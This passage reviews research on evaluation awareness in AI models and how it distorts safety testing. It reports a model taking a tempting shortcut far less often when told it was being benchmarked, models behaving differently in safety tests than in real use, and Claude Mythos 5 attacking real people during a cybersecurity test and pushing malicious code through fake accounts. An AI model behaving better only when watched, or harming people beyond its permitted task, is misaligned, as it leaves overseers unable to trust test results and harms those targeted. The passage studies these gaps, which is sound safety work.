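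Anthropic used a different measure for the same model. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. This measure comes closer to showing an effect on behavior, but cheema points out that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much.

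Other evidence on the direction is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the related model Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version (57 and 53 percent). In this case, testing would make the model look better than it is. peralice called the result very tentative, and had picked the comparison because it seemed likely to be the most revealing.

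Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found the opposite in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured shifted the results substantially, in one direction if the description was correct and in the other if it was incorrect. A model that wrongly guesses the purpose of a test may therefore fail it and still behave well in real use.

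Because the effects go in both directions, testers cannot correct a good result by subtracting a fixed amount. They can also disagree about what caused an improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found newer models better behaved than Claude Mythos 5, but disagreed about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the tests.

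Mythos 5 attacked real people during an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation to examine whether the model had mistaken the people for part of a simulation, an error a developer might be tempted to excuse. The model's reasoning often described the targets as simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

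Testers can avoid some of this uncertainty by measuring how a model behaves in real use, as OpenAI has begun to do, but a new model has no record of real use when it is first deployed.
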